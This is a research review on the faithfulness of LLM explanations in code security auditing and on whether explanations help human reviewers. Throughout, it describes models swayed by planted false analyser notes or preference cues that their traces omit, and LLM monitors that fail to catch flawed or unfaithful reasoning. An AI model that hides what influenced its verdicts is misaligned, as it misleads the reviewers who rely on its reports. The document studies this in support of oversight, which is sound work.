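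The difficulty of establishing that something is absent is probably not the main reason false assurances are refuted less often. When Liu and Gao told deepseek-chat to check every claim, it refuted false assurances and false alarms about equally often (last row of the table). Some difference remained for whole functions. Among 57 pairs, the model refuted every false assurance in 36 vulnerable functions and every false alarm in 48 patched ones. But it also rejected 45% of the true warnings, so some of its success against false alarms may come from a general tendency to reject warnings.

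The researchers then wrote down a prediction and tested it on seven new models, all with reasoning turned off. They measured how far false assurances pushed verdicts towards "safe" and subtracted how far false alarms pushed them towards "vulnerable". The average difference was 16 percentage points (95% confidence interval 10 to 24). Four of the seven models caught significantly fewer vulnerabilities with false assurances. Detection fell most for GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, by 19 points each. False alarms did not significantly lower the accuracy of any of the 11 configurations.

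The size of the effect varies between samples of code. On a later set of functions, deepseek-chat lost only 6 points to false assurances, which could be chance. But qwen-plus, an Alibaba model that had seemed unaffected on the first set, lost 11.

### When the notes "confirm" a check

Some of the misled answers contain the phrase "the static analysis notes confirm". The code does not support the reason these answers give, but the reader can see that it came from the notes. A reviewer can open line 12, find no check there and discard the verdict. If the same model writes only that the index cannot be negative, the reader will probably take this for the model's own analysis, though the note may have had the same influence.

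An answer that doesn't dispute a false note may cite the note openly, repeat its content without naming the source, or ignore it. The dispute rates don't show how often each happens, so we can't conclude from the 28% that the other 72% of answers concealed an influence.

A trace may mention a cue without stating a decision to act on it. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) draw this distinction in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*. They gave 15 open-weight models information about a user's preferences, such as political leanings, and looked for answers that followed those preferences. They excluded cases where the same model had already taken a firm position without the cue.

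Every model stated its decision more often when the information was in the user's message than when a tool, such as a search of the user's email, returned it. The difference ranged from 8 to 77 percentage points. The models also stated their decisions less often when they had to infer the preference from raw material, such as a browsing history, than when they read a summary.

This may matter for auditing agents that run a static analyser and receive its output through a tool. Liu and Gao put their notes directly into the prompt, where the models in the preference study were more candid. That result may not carry over from political preferences to buffer checks, but it is a reason not to assume that agents would cite such notes as openly.

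Gema and colleagues also told the models to attribute each relevant piece of information to its source and explain how it shaped the answer. The instruction narrowed the gap in silent influence between tools and user messages for seven models and widened it for four. For four of those seven, it narrowed mainly because the models silently followed the user's message more often, not because they became more open about tools.

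Having a second model read the trace does not reliably reveal influences that the trace leaves out. The researchers asked GPT-5.6-Luna to rate how much each answer had been tailored to a preference. With both the trace and the answer, its accuracy score was 0.71 to 0.73, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Adding the trace improved that score by at most 0.02 over the answer alone, with no clear improvement for cues that came from tools.

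### Telling the model to check, and checking separately

Since deepseek-chat could refute most false assurances when asked, Liu and Gao looked for a prompt that would make it do so during an audit. The best one presented each assurance as a claim to verify instead of a fact. On the first set of functions, it raised accuracy under false assurances from 64% to 82%. On 192 new pairs, accuracy rose only from 38% to 45%, which could be chance. Liu and Gao concluded that they had overestimated the effect by choosing the best of several prompts on the same functions they used to measure it.

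Printing the cited source line next to the note didn't help either. The model still did not use the contradiction when `return -1;` appeared beside the claim that the line checked an index.

Checking the notes in a separate step before the audit worked better. Another call to the same model compared each note with the code, and the audit prompt then listed the refuted claims under a heading that warned against relying on them. On 300 new pairs, accuracy under false assurances rose from 54% to 66%, and it did not fall when the notes were true. The number of answers that disputed a note rose from 56 to 114 out of 141. In earlier tests, deleting the refuted claims without comment had helped less.

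For qwen-plus, the rise in accuracy from 78% to 84% was not statistically significant, and the model's answers disputed notes about as often as before. Good evidence therefore supports the separate check for one model, and the check requires an extra call per function. It protects the verdict from a false note whether or not the final explanation would have disclosed the note's influence.

### When a missing mention counts as evidence

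Leaving a cue out of an explanation is misleading only if it influenced the verdict. If the model would have called the function safe anyway, an explanation that ignores the analyser's note may be entirely faithful. When given false assurances, for example, deepseek-chat failed to catch 30 of 83 vulnerable functions, but it had also failed to catch 20 of those 30 when given true notes. There is evidence that the false notes changed the outcome only for the other 10, and in two of these the model gave no verdict.

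A changed verdict doesn't prove that a cue influenced the model, because models can give different answers to the same prompt. In a multiple-choice test, a random change has only about a one-in-three chance of landing on the hinted answer. An audit usually has two possible verdicts, so any change from "vulnerable" to "safe" will look as if the model followed a reassuring cue. Repeated runs help distinguish random changes from the effect of the cue. When Shahriar and colleagues ran part of their experiment three times, 37 of 42 differences in detection remained clearly distinguishable from zero. The other five all involved GPT 5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

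Someone reading a single finding has none of these comparisons. If the explanation doesn't mention the author's rank, the rank may still have influenced the verdict, or it may have had no effect. Only another run without that cue would provide evidence either way.

Researchers also disagree about what an omission proves when the hint did change the answer. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that the omission may show only that the explanation is incomplete, because a network's computation involves more factors than a short text can list. They tested this by sampling many answers to each question from three small models. If a model had only compressed its reasoning, they expected some of its explanations to mention the hint.

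When the hint came from a professor, Gemma 3 4B mentioned it at least once in 16 attempts for almost 90% of the questions. The other two models did so for fewer than 50%. Extra attempts made little difference when the hint was in the question's metadata or marked with black squares. Zaman and Srivastava take this pattern as evidence that many explanations left out the professor's hint because they were incomplete.

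The grader's errors weaken this result. Only 36% of the mentions it reported were real, and it found only 31% of the real ones. Over 16 attempts, the grader has more chances to report a mention that isn't there, which could account for part of the rise. These false reports would not easily explain why the other kinds of hint showed so little change.

The distinction between unfaithful and incomplete explanations is sound in principle, because a trace can accurately describe part of what produced an answer. Zaman and Srivastava also swapped traces between prompts and report that a trace that doesn't mention a hint can still carry some of its influence to the answer. But an auditor receives one explanation, not 16. If it omits the false note that changed the verdict from "vulnerable" to "safe", the auditor lacks the one fact that would have exposed the error, whichever term is used.

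### Why one passed test is not enough

GPT-OSS-120B had the second-highest acknowledgement rate in Young's test, at 84.9%, but its rate for the hint about an earlier conversation was 16.7%. Tests using only the other hints would have given good reason to trust its traces and missed this failure. The same could happen in a code audit if a model openly cites a static analyser but never mentions that the author's rank influenced its verdict.

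Models may also acknowledge a cue more often when it looks improper. Young cites a study of logic puzzles in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. In Young's own results, the rates were also highest for hints involving stolen answers and exploited graders. The cues in an ordinary audit, such as a passed scan or a respected author, look harmless, so high rates for suspicious hints may be poor evidence of how often models acknowledge them.

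Even when a model truthfully mentions an influence, the rest of its explanation may also be inaccurate. A model can correctly report that it relied on the analyser's note and then describe its own code analysis, which had no effect on the verdict. In the ethnicity example, even the mention was a poor indication of what influenced the model.

The main limit of a cue test is that it covers only the influences someone thought to plant. Nobody had added a hint to `get_conn_text`, the function in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 flagged the wrong call. If a resemblance to other vulnerable code led to that verdict, an experimenter can't remove it as easily as a sentence about the author, because rewriting the code changes many features at once.

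## Testing whether the written reasoning produces the verdict

Testing the reasoning itself is more direct than planting cues. Researchers can alter the trace and see whether the answer changes, or measure and alter the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally. Outsiders can't run either test on most commercial models, because the first requires the raw trace and the second requires the model's weights. Most of the evidence therefore comes from open-weight models and from developers studying their own models.

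### Cutting and altering the trace

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, introduced four tests that later work still builds on.

| Change to the trace | Question behind it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cut it off after each sentence and ask for the answer | Had the model settled on its answer before it finished writing? | Depends heavily on the task |
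| Insert a mistake and let the model write the rest | The same | Depends heavily on the task |
| Replace the text with rows of dots | Does the extra computing time alone make answers better? | No gain in accuracy |
| Reword it | Does the exact wording carry hidden information? | Accuracy about the same |

The test used a model with 175 billion parameters and eight sets of multiple-choice questions. Reasoning changed the model's answer more than 60% of the time on algebra problems, but less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions. A model with 13 billion parameters changed its answer after reasoning more often than the larger one on seven of the eight sets, probably because the larger model could already answer many of the questions without reasoning. These models are old, so the method matters more today than the rates.

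Suppose a model writes that the code copies data into a buffer, and then that nothing checks the length. If the model already answers "vulnerable" when its reasoning is cut off before the second point, it didn't need to write that point to reach its verdict. But the point may still be true, and the missing check may even be what led the model to its verdict. Lanham and colleagues accept that reasoning written after the decision can be faithful. If the cut changes the verdict, the model was using the text, though the text may omit other influences. Lanham and colleagues could not check their tests against the model's real reasoning because they had no independent way to observe it.

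*RFEval* (2026), a newer test of this kind, found that in code generation the answer often stayed the same after the reasoning was altered. Writing code is a different task from auditing it, so this is only weak evidence of what an auditor might see.

### What a changed answer is worth

Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026), in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, compared editing the text of a model's reasoning steps with altering the model's activations. They gave small Qwen3 models lists of invented facts, along with questions that took two to six lookups to answer, with each lookup written out as a step. In one test they changed the name in a step. In the other they left the text unchanged and replaced the activations at that step with those from a run in which the step had a different result. In both tests they knew in advance what the new answer should be if the model used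 the step.

For the model with 4 billion parameters, editing the text produced the predicted answer 88.2% of the time, and replacing the activations did so 76.9% of the time. The gap was widest on the easiest questions, at 20 percentage points. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane conclude that text edits overstate how much the model relies on its steps, since a model given an altered step may just be rereading a transcript that is no longer consistent. But part of the gap may come from limits in replacing activations, since even replacing those of the underlying fact in the prompt produced the predicted answer only 83% of the time.

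Removing a step can also mislead in the opposite direction, by making unfaithful reasoning look faithful. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi, 2026) compared a common step-removal score with human labels of traces as faithful or unfaithful. The score is high when removing steps changes how likely the model is to give its answer, which is supposed to indicate faithful reasoning. But the unfaithful traces tended to score higher. The score's accuracy at telling the two kinds of trace apart was 0.349 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, clearly worse than guessing.

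Their explanation is that a model that has really solved a problem can work out a missing step again, whereas an argument written to justify an answer already chosen may fail without it. If so, an auditor who deletes a sentence from a sound analysis of an overflow and gets the same verdict shouldn't conclude that the sentence played no part in reaching it.

### Reading the activations

Researchers who look inside the network often start with a probe, a simple classifier trained to predict something from the model's activations. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) used probes on activations from before the model had written any reasoning, and they could already predict the final answer. Pushing the activations along the direction the probe had found changed the answer. When this made the model answer wrongly, the reasoning it then wrote sometimes had false premises, sometimes reached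 a conclusion that didn't follow, and fairly often did both. None of the tasks involved security.

Li and colleagues studied 200 security tasks covering injection, memory safety and use-after-free, mainly using DeepSeek-14B, a small open-weight reasoning model. They fed the model's earlier output back into it, recorded its activations over at most 256 tokens, and trained probes to predict whether the text identified a vulnerability, traced the flow of data or assessed exploitability. Fixed rules labelled the text using cue words and structure, so the labels record whether a step appears, not whether it is right.

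The probes scored between 0.84 and 0.98 on the same scale, but a classifier that saw only which words occurred in the text did about as well. Li and colleagues measured the model's activations while it was reading the text, so the activations would reflect the text regardless of what had produced the original verdict. The probes also had no greater advantage over the word-based classifier on the model's own analyses than on those of a larger model, DeepSeek-70B.

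In 170 of the 200 cases, data preparation had also removed the reasoning block and kept only the explanation after it. The probe results therefore mostly apply to the explanation a user would read, not the reasoning trace.

### Removing one direction

Li and colleagues then intervened on the direction in the activations that best predicted whether the text identified a vulnerability. They fixed the activations along it at their average value while the model read the code and wrote its answer. For comparison, they did the same with five random directions. Two runs without intervention gave identical texts, so random variation between runs can't explain the changes.

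Removing the direction changed the verdict in 15 of 59 cases, while removing random directions changed it in 5 to 11. It also removed the statement identifying a vulnerability in 13 of the 27 cases that had one. The first result narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.051) and the second meets it (p = 0.034), but neither p-value is corrected for the number of tests. The researchers could extract a verdict both with and without the intervention in only 36 of the 59 cases. All 15 changes came from those 36, and the other 23 cases are not evidence that the verdict stayed the same.

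This is some evidence that the direction influences the verdict, but not that the written reasoning does. The direction might carry a general impression that the code looks dangerous, which leads the model to write both the word "vulnerable" and a paragraph about `strcpy`. Removing it would then change both the verdict and the paragraph, even if the paragraph had no effect on the verdict and named the wrong call. Li and colleagues claim only causal evidence relevant to faithfulness, and say that the tests do not show selective control of the step they had named.

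### Looking for the parts that decide

In *Dissecting the Black Box*, Al Atiiq, Zhou and Gehrmann (2026) looked for the parts of a network that separate vulnerable code from safe code. They studied one small model, Google's Gemma-2-2b, which has 2 billion parameters and no special training for the task. It classified 472 C and C++ functions from PrimeVul, half of them vulnerable.

Al Atiiq and colleagues ranked the model's attention heads, the components that select which earlier parts of the text to draw on, by how differently they behaved on safe and vulnerable code. The top five all focused more sharply on safe code. They call these heads "safety detectors" and conclude that the model mainly detects signs of safety, such as bounds checks, and outputs "vulnerable" when it detects none.

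They also disabled parts of the network and retested functions that the model had classified correctly:

| Disabled part | Vulnerable functions still caught | Safe functions still cleared |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Layer 6 | 27.7% | 94.6% |
| Layer 10 | 19.3% | 96.9% |
| Layer 11 | 6.0% | 64.9% |
| 20 neurons in layer 7 | 50.6% | 94.1% |
| One attention head in layer 0 | 61.5% | 95.1% |

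These results show that the verdict depends on those parts, but they fit poorly with the idea of safety detectors. If the model answered "vulnerable" whenever it found no sign of safety, disabling a safety detector should make it flag more safe code. Disabling the head in the last row, which is one of the five, mostly made the model miss vulnerable functions instead. The model seems to answer "safe" unless something shifts it toward "vulnerable".

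The percentages also imply that the retest covered about 83 vulnerable and 222 safe functions. If those were all the functions the model classified correctly, it detected only about a third of the 236 vulnerable ones. The mechanism may therefore be that of a weak detector strongly biased toward answering "safe". Al Atiiq and colleagues warn that other models may work differently.

The study traced how a model produced a one-word classification, so there was no written reasoning to compare with the mechanism. If the mechanism were well established, such a comparison would help test an explanation. For example, an explanation that cites a missing bounds check would be better supported if the model had internally searched for one than if it had reacted to a function name. No one has yet made this comparison for the models that write today's security findings.

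### Three judges with the answer key

Li and colleagues also asked whether other models could judge the written reasoning. For each task, a jury of GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-4.1 received the code, the trace, the final answer and the reference answer, then voted on whether the analysis was correct, partially correct or incorrect. People had labelled the same analyses without seeing the jury's decisions.

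The jury agreed with the human label on 42% of DeepSeek-14B's 59 analyses. Calling every analysis correct would have matched the human label on 53%. The jury also did worse than this all-correct baseline on the analyses by two larger models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-70B. Of the 34 incorrect analyses across all three models, the jury labelled only 4 incorrect, 27 partially correct and 3 fully correct.

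The jury's rejections were no more reliable. Of the 25 analyses it labelled incorrect, people had labelled 18 correct and three partially correct. Under a stricter rubric that required quoted code as evidence for every condition of the flaw, the jury labelled almost no analyses correct.

The jury does better when the only question is whether an analysis is fully correct. It scored 66% on DeepSeek-14B's analyses against the same baseline of 53%, although the difference could be chance. Li and colleagues also chose the test cases to overrepresent the monitor's errors, so a random sample would probably give higher figures. A second expert who received the same material as the jury agreed moderately with the first set of human labels, so the task was not impossible, but the jury agreed only slightly with either set. Newer models may well be better judges, as Li and colleagues expect.

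### The null-character argument

One of the three incorrect analyses that the jury fully accepted is the argument mentioned at the start, that a null character makes `strlen` return too small a number, causing an overflow. The program measures a string with `strlen`, reserves space for two copies, and fills that space with `strcpy` and `strcat`.

Suppose the input is `AB`, a null character, and then `CD`. `strlen` stops at the null character and returns 2, so the program reserves five bytes, which is twice that length plus one. `strcpy` and `strcat` also stop at the null character, so neither reaches `CD`. `strcpy` copies `AB`, then `strcat` adds another `AB` and a terminator. The result takes up exactly five bytes.

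The argument is persuasive because its first half, that `strlen` returns less than the full amount of data, is true. A juror who checks only that claim will find nothing wrong and will miss that the copying functions follow the same rule. The jury had the reference answer and still accepted the argument unanimously.

The trace could be faithful despite the mistake, because DeepSeek-14B may have reached its verdict through this bad argument. A jury that misses the error has failed to judge the content, and longer or more faithful traces wouldn't necessarily help it.

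A monitor's success is also weak evidence of how a model works. In a second study, Li and colleagues added a professor's endorsement of a wrong answer to factual questions. As the monitor, GPT-5.4 correctly identified whether the endorsement had changed the answer in all 22 selected cases. But a rule that used only the final answer did just as well, and seven searches inside the network failed to isolate a compact mechanism behind the change.

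### Unfaithful reasoning behind wrong answers

Instead of doing this work, a team might use an automatic detector of unfaithful reasoning to decide which findings need attention. Angdembay and colleagues tested such detectors on 1,303 human-labelled traces from four models. The questions covered logic, algebra, biology and common misconceptions, but not code.

People labelled 45% of the traces with wrong answers as unfaithful, compared with 14% of those with correct answers. A wrong answer therefore predicted unfaithfulness at least as well as any of the algorithmic detectors, which measured, for example, the effect of removing steps or whether each step followed from earlier ones. Only an LLM judge, GPT-4o mini, did better.

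Angdembay and colleagues found that the detectors were weakest on wrong answers, which contained most of the unfaithful reasoning. On correct answers, the better algorithmic detectors scored 0.63 to 0.67, although two of them worked only when their scores were reversed. On wrong answers, none was detectably better than guessing. The LLM judge scored 0.830 on correct answers and 0.679 on wrong ones. A probe of Llama 3.1 8B's activations found some signal of unfaithfulness in the wrong answers, but the same method found no clear signal in Qwen 2.5 7B.

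The people who labelled the traces could probably tell which answers were wrong, which may have made them more likely to call the reasoning unfaithful. That bias can't easily explain why the detectors did worse among the wrong answers alone. The result matters little for a single finding, because checking the code can expose a wrong verdict whether the reasoning was faithful but mistaken, or made up. It matters more to a team that wants to check only findings with suspicious reasoning, because the detectors may add little when the verdicts are wrong.

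### When a model cannot do without written steps

The best argument for trusting traces concerns tasks that a model can't complete without them. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) bases this argument on the structure of the transformer, the type of network behind nearly all leading models. A transformer processes each token through a fixed number of layers, and a result from a late layer can return to an early one only if the model writes it as text and then reads it. A calculation with more consecutive steps than the layers can perform must therefore use the written text as working memory.

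Emmons and colleagues, in a 2025 paper that Li and colleagues cite, distinguish written reasoning that rationalises an answer afterwards from written reasoning that carries out part of the computation. In the second case, a model can't get the answer without writing out the reasoning.

The argument has limits, most of which Korbak and colleagues state themselves. It guarantees only that some of the reasoning is in the text. A model could also use words in ways that people don't understand, although current models mostly write in ordinary language. Future models may be able to do more of their reasoning in their activations. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026), which studies grade-school mathematics, points out that even a necessary trace may show the reader the wrong derivation.

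No published test appears to show that vulnerability verdicts meet this condition, which would require a model to reach correct verdicts with written steps and fail on the same code without them. The closest evidence comes from Huang and colleagues, who trained five small models with and without written reasoning. In separating vulnerable functions from unrelated harmless ones, the versions without reasoning were right 75% to 82% of the time, and those with it were right 62% to 68% of the time. Written steps were therefore not necessary for that task, which a model can do partly by recognising what vulnerable code tends to look like.

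Telling vulnerable functions from their patched versions is more likely to require several steps of reasoning. On this task, the model versions without reasoning scored 56% to 58%, and those with it scored 52% to 54%. About 57% of the test functions were vulnerable, so a model that flagged every function would have done about as well as the versions without reasoning. Neither group could really do the task, so the result can't show whether written steps are necessary for it.

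More reasoning seems to help agents that search for flaws. *SWE-Test* (2026) ran the model GLM-5.1 at three levels of reasoning effort, with 60 attempts at each. With feedback, the agent succeeded 15 times at low effort and 23 times at high effort. Without feedback, it succeeded 4 times at low effort, twice at medium and 11 times at high. These differences could partly be chance, and even the lowest setting still allowed some reasoning. Reasoning is still more plausibly necessary for a long search through a large program than for a yes-or-no verdict on one function, because the agent has to keep track of many intermediate results. But its final explanation may leave those results out, and providers often withhold the trace that contains them.

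## What controlled studies show about explanations and human reviewers

Researchers can learn about a model by testing its reasoning traces, but they need experiments with people to learn whether an explanation helps a reviewer make better decisions about code, because that depends partly on the reviewer. In these experiments, they give participants findings that include some false alarms, vary the explanations, and record what the participants do.

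These experiments measure several outcomes, which need not change together:

- correct triage, the share of findings that participants rightly accept as real or dismiss as false alarms
- correct fixes, the share of proposed repairs that would remove the flaw
- time per finding
- satisfaction, or how clear and useful participants find the tool
- trust, which can mean how far participants say they believe the tool or how often they accept its answers

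More trust in a tool is an improvement only if its findings are reliable. Suppose a reviewer checks 50 real findings and 50 false alarms. Without explanations, the reviewer accepts 30 of the real findings and 20 of the false alarms. With explanations, the reviewer accepts 40 and 30. The reviewer now accepts 70 findings instead of 50 but still makes 60 correct decisions out of 100. An experiment can detect this only if it includes wrong answers and reports separately how often people accept them.

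### The cost of checking

Overreliance means accepting a wrong answer from an AI system. Before *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022), most experiments had found that explanations left overreliance unchanged or made it worse. The paper argues that people choose whether to overrely by weighing effort against benefit. They can do the task alone, check the AI's answer, or accept it unchecked. Accepting takes no effort, so people check only when being right is worth the work. If checking the explanation takes as long as doing the task, the explanation gives them no new reason to check.

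Researchers had 731 people solve mazes with a simulated AI. In easy mazes, people accepted the AI's wrong answers about as often with an explanation as without one. In harder mazes, which took more effort to solve alone, people accepted fewer wrong answers when they had an explanation, and fewer still when the explanation was easier to follow. They also accepted fewer wrong answers when a correct answer paid more.

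Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, make the stronger claim that explanations improve such decisions only to the extent that they let a person verify the answer. A highlighted path through a maze lets a person do this because following a path is faster than searching for one. Highlighting the words that led a model to call a film review positive doesn't help with verification, because the reader still has to judge the review.

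Fok and Weld list 29 results from earlier experiments. In five of them the explanation allowed verification, and in all five the person and the AI together did better than either alone. The team also did better in three of the other 24, but in those three it did so without explanations too. Fok and Weld themselves judged which explanations allowed verification, and they were explaining results already published, so this pattern is weaker evidence than a successful prediction would be. The maze experiments, which are among the five, are stronger evidence because they directly varied how much effort checking took.

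In Fok and Weld's theory, faithfulness is "largely irrelevant" to a decision about a single case because the reviewer can check whether the answer is correct. They leave open the possibility that faithful explanations help people debug a model or predict its performance on other cases, which matters once a team no longer checks every verdict.

A reviewer can follow an explanation that traces a web request to a system command step by step, like the path through the maze. If the explanation is wrong, the code may still be unsafe, because another path could reach the command. Explanations should therefore help reviewers more with confirming real flaws than with dismissing false alarms.

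### Readers who cannot check the answer

*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) studied people who had little means of checking the answers they were shown. High school graduates judged DeepSeek-R1's answers to mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from a difficult Indian engineering entrance exam. Each person judged eight answers, four of them wrong, and earned 25 cents for each correct judgement. Five groups of 25 saw different material with the answers, including DeepSeek-R1's raw traces, GPT-4o mini's summaries of those traces, and arguments that DeepSeek V3 wrote after the fact.

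| Shown with the answer | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 |
| The reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 |
| A summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 |
| An argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 |

Palod and colleagues' results only partly support their conclusion that traces and one-sided arguments persuade people whether or not the answer is right, and that only two-sided arguments improve people's judgement. One-sided arguments raised the acceptance of wrong answers by about four points, but traces did not raise it, and people who saw traces told right answers from wrong ones just as well as people who saw two-sided arguments. Every kind of explanation also lowered false trust, which the paper defines as the share of accepted answers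 that were wrong, from 47.3% with no explanation to between 40.9% and 43.9%.

The two-sided arguments produced the lowest acceptance of wrong answers. But each percentage comes from about 100 judgements by 25 people, and the main text gives no significance tests, so the seven-point drop could be due to chance. The wider gap between acceptance of right and wrong answers in the groups that saw explanations could also be due to chance. If the gap is real, it is evidence against the strongest version of the verification theory, unless some participants could check individual steps of problems they couldn't solve.

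Participants rated the one-sided arguments as helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer in 83% of cases, and the raw traces in only 56.5%. But a different model wrote the arguments after DeepSeek-R1 had answered, so although they were more plausible than the traces, they could not have been more faithful to how DeepSeek-R1 reached its answer.

People also judged answers less accurately when they found the trace helpful. They accepted 86.7% of those answers and judged 55.8% correctly, compared with 35.6% accepted and 66.7% judged correctly when they found the trace unhelpful. Most of the answers with unhelpful traces were wrong, so a confusing trace seems to have served as a warning. A tidier summary could remove that warning. Among people who thought they might solve a problem given more time, those with summaries judged 51.8% of answers correctly, compared with 61.7% for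 those with raw traces. These subgroups are small, but the result is relevant because several providers give their customers summaries.

Security reviewers can usually check the code, so the experiment is most relevant to someone who doesn't know the programming language or has only ten minutes to review a hundred findings.

### Two studies of SAFE

SAFE is a plugin for the code editor IntelliJ IDEA. A static analyser finds the possible flaws and a language model only explains them, so the verdict a developer reviews comes from the analyser. *Explaining Software Vulnerabilities with Large Language Models* (2025) introduced the first version and reported that experts considered its explanations helpful for developers with beginner to intermediate security experience. The experts judged how the explanations read but did not use them to work through findings in their own projects.

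*Code-Grounded Agentic Explanations for Static Analysis Vulnerability Findings* (Johnson, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with human participants. In the earlier one, 20 students and professionals judged from screenshots of warnings whether each vulnerability was real. Some warnings came with explanations by GPT-4, and others were shown as presented by Qodana, a static analysis plugin. Thirteen of the 20 preferred GPT-4's explanations, which averaged 4.24 on a six-point scale, compared with 3.45 for Qodana.

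The prototype did not measurably improve participants' judgements. People who began with the prototype classified 52% of warnings correctly with it and 56% with Qodana. Those who began with Qodana classified 30% correctly with the prototype and 24% with Qodana, both below the 50% expected from guessing. Accuracy differed far more between the groups than between the tools. Participants also found the explanations too long, and the fixed format sometimes led the model to explain a false alarm as if it were a real flaw.

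Johnson and colleagues then redesigned SAFE. The older version made a single request to a model and let the reader choose a beginner, intermediate or advanced explanation. In the new version, an agent has to look up the analyser's rule and read the project's code before it writes the explanation. The explanation starts with one sentence, and further detail is optional. Each step in the data flow has a short note and a link to the line of code.

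Twenty-four people used both versions on an unpublished Java web application. The order of the versions and the findings used with each were balanced. With each version, participants had 15 minutes to give a verdict and propose a fix for each of five findings.

| Outcome | Older version | Newer version | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct triage, with "unsure" counted as wrong | 0.46 | 0.53 | .59 |
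| Proposed fixes rated correct | 19% | 41% | .069 |
| Time per finding, average of participants' medians | 5.1 minutes | 4.7 minutes | .21 |
| Usability score out of 100 | 77.3 | 85.0 | .011 |

Only the result for usability is statistically significant at the usual .05 level. The estimated improvement in fixes is large but uncertain. Johnson and colleagues write in the abstract that the odds of a correct fix were 2.6 times higher, but that figure is for the odds of a better rating on a four-level scale. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.93 to 7.09, so the true effect could be nothing or very large. The ratings cover 64 proposed fixes for real flaws. About half of these were taken from what participants said aloud, because they had left the form blank. The two raters did not know which version each proposal came from.

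The triage result is weak evidence either way, as Johnson and colleagues acknowledge. Participants recorded only 124 of the 240 possible decisions, and just one person completed all five findings with both versions. Accuracy also depended more on the set of findings than on the tool. Across both versions, it was 0.41 on one set and 0.64 on the other.

Both versions gave explanations, so the experiment cannot show whether having one is better than having none. It also cannot isolate the effect of the links to the code, because both versions had clickable steps that made checking easy. In the older version, 10 of the 17 participants with usable logs clicked on data-flow steps. In the newer version, 11 of 16 jumped from a step to the code, 106 times in all.

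### Why flat trust may be good news

Participants rated their trust in the tool's assessment almost the same for both versions, with a difference of 0.04 on a five-point scale. Johnson and colleagues had expected the newer explanations to raise trust because they cite evidence readers can check. But five of the ten findings were false alarms, and an ideal explanation would have lowered trust in those and raised it in the other five. Participants gave only one trust rating for each version, so we can't tell from the average whether this happened.

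The newer format may even mislead the reader when the analyser is wrong, because the agent is not allowed to give its own verdict and must include an attack scenario and a fix in every explanation. For a false alarm, the explanation resembles the one-sided arguments in Palod and colleagues' experiment, except that the reader can follow the links and find the mistake.

The interviews suggest that some people used the links this way. Six participants reported that following the data flow or seeing the marked lines made them more confident. Two others said that the marks made the work easier but did not make the assessment more believable. In 20 of the 24 interviews, participants wanted the developer to keep the final judgement. Several mentioned false alarms, and one pointed out that the assistant would not be held responsible. The two people who coded the interviews agreed on only 47% of the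 passages they compared, so these counts are rough.

The participants also differ from professional auditors. Ten were software developers and only one was a security engineer. Fourteen had never used a static analyser for security, and half had less than a year of experience with Java. Even reading the linked code may have taken them a lot of effort.

### SECGen and the value of a suggested patch

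SECGen also rewrites warnings from a static analyser, the widely used CodeQL. It has GPT-4o describe the flaw, where it is, why it matters and how an attacker could use it, then adds a suggested patch. *Interpretable Vulnerability Detection Reports* (Mamede, Campos and colleagues, 2025) compared SECGen's reports with CodeQL's own and with those of Amazon Q, an AI assistant. The 25 participants, including 14 novices and four experts, each repaired three C programs of about 100 lines. All three programs had the same kind of flaw, the use of a pointer to memory that was no longer valid.

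People answered questions about the flaw no better with SECGen's reports than with CodeQL's. They did better with SECGen's reports than with Amazon Q's, but Amazon Q had identified the flaw in only one of the three programs, so that comparison doesn't separate the quality of the writing from the accuracy of the tool.

Participants repaired programs faster with SECGen. For the first program, the statistical model's estimated time to a correct patch was about 211 seconds with SECGen and 316 with CodeQL, so the paper reports that SECGen users took 67% as long. These times exclude participants who failed to produce a correct patch. SECGen was the only tool to suggest a patch written for the program in question, and CodeQL suggested none. Participants may therefore have saved time by having a patch to copy, without understanding the flaw any better.

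The effect of CodeQL's reports on patch quality is unclear because the paper's text and regression results conflict. According to the text, the reports led to more patches that remove the flaw but change how the program behaves. The regression results instead show more patches that fail to remove the flaw.

The same distinction may explain why fixes seemed to improve more than triage in the SAFE experiment. A suggested patch makes repair easier but doesn't help reviewers decide whether the flaw exists. Reviewers also have to check the patch itself. For one of the three programs, SECGen's patch removed the flaw but changed the program's behaviour or a function's interface. The study has no count of how many participants copied that patch unchanged, which would show whether they had checked it.

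Some participants did become better at recognising a wrong report. After working with SECGen's and CodeQL's reports on other programs, four novices noticed that Amazon Q's reports described flaws that were not there. The real flaw was the same kind every time, so the novices may have learned from the earlier reports what to look for. Mamede and colleagues say they need more data to confirm the cause.

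### Novices and experts in reverse engineering

Reverse engineers work out what a compiled program does without its source code, which is much harder than reading a short function. In *Decompiling the Synergy*, Basque, Doria and colleagues (2026) observed 24 novices and 24 self-described experts for 109 hours. Each participant analysed one program with a language model's help and another without it. The model could summarise functions, suggest names, recognise known algorithms, look for vulnerabilities and answer questions. *Potential and Challenges of Large Language Models for Reverse Engineering* (2025) reports that the default model was GPT-4o, so the results reflect help from a model that is now old.

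Novices understood the programs about 98% faster with the model, which brought them level with the experts. The experts had no significant overall gain. According to a summary by EURECOM, one of the institutions behind the study, experts recognised known algorithms two to three times faster but often spent the time they saved on unfamiliar parts of the program.

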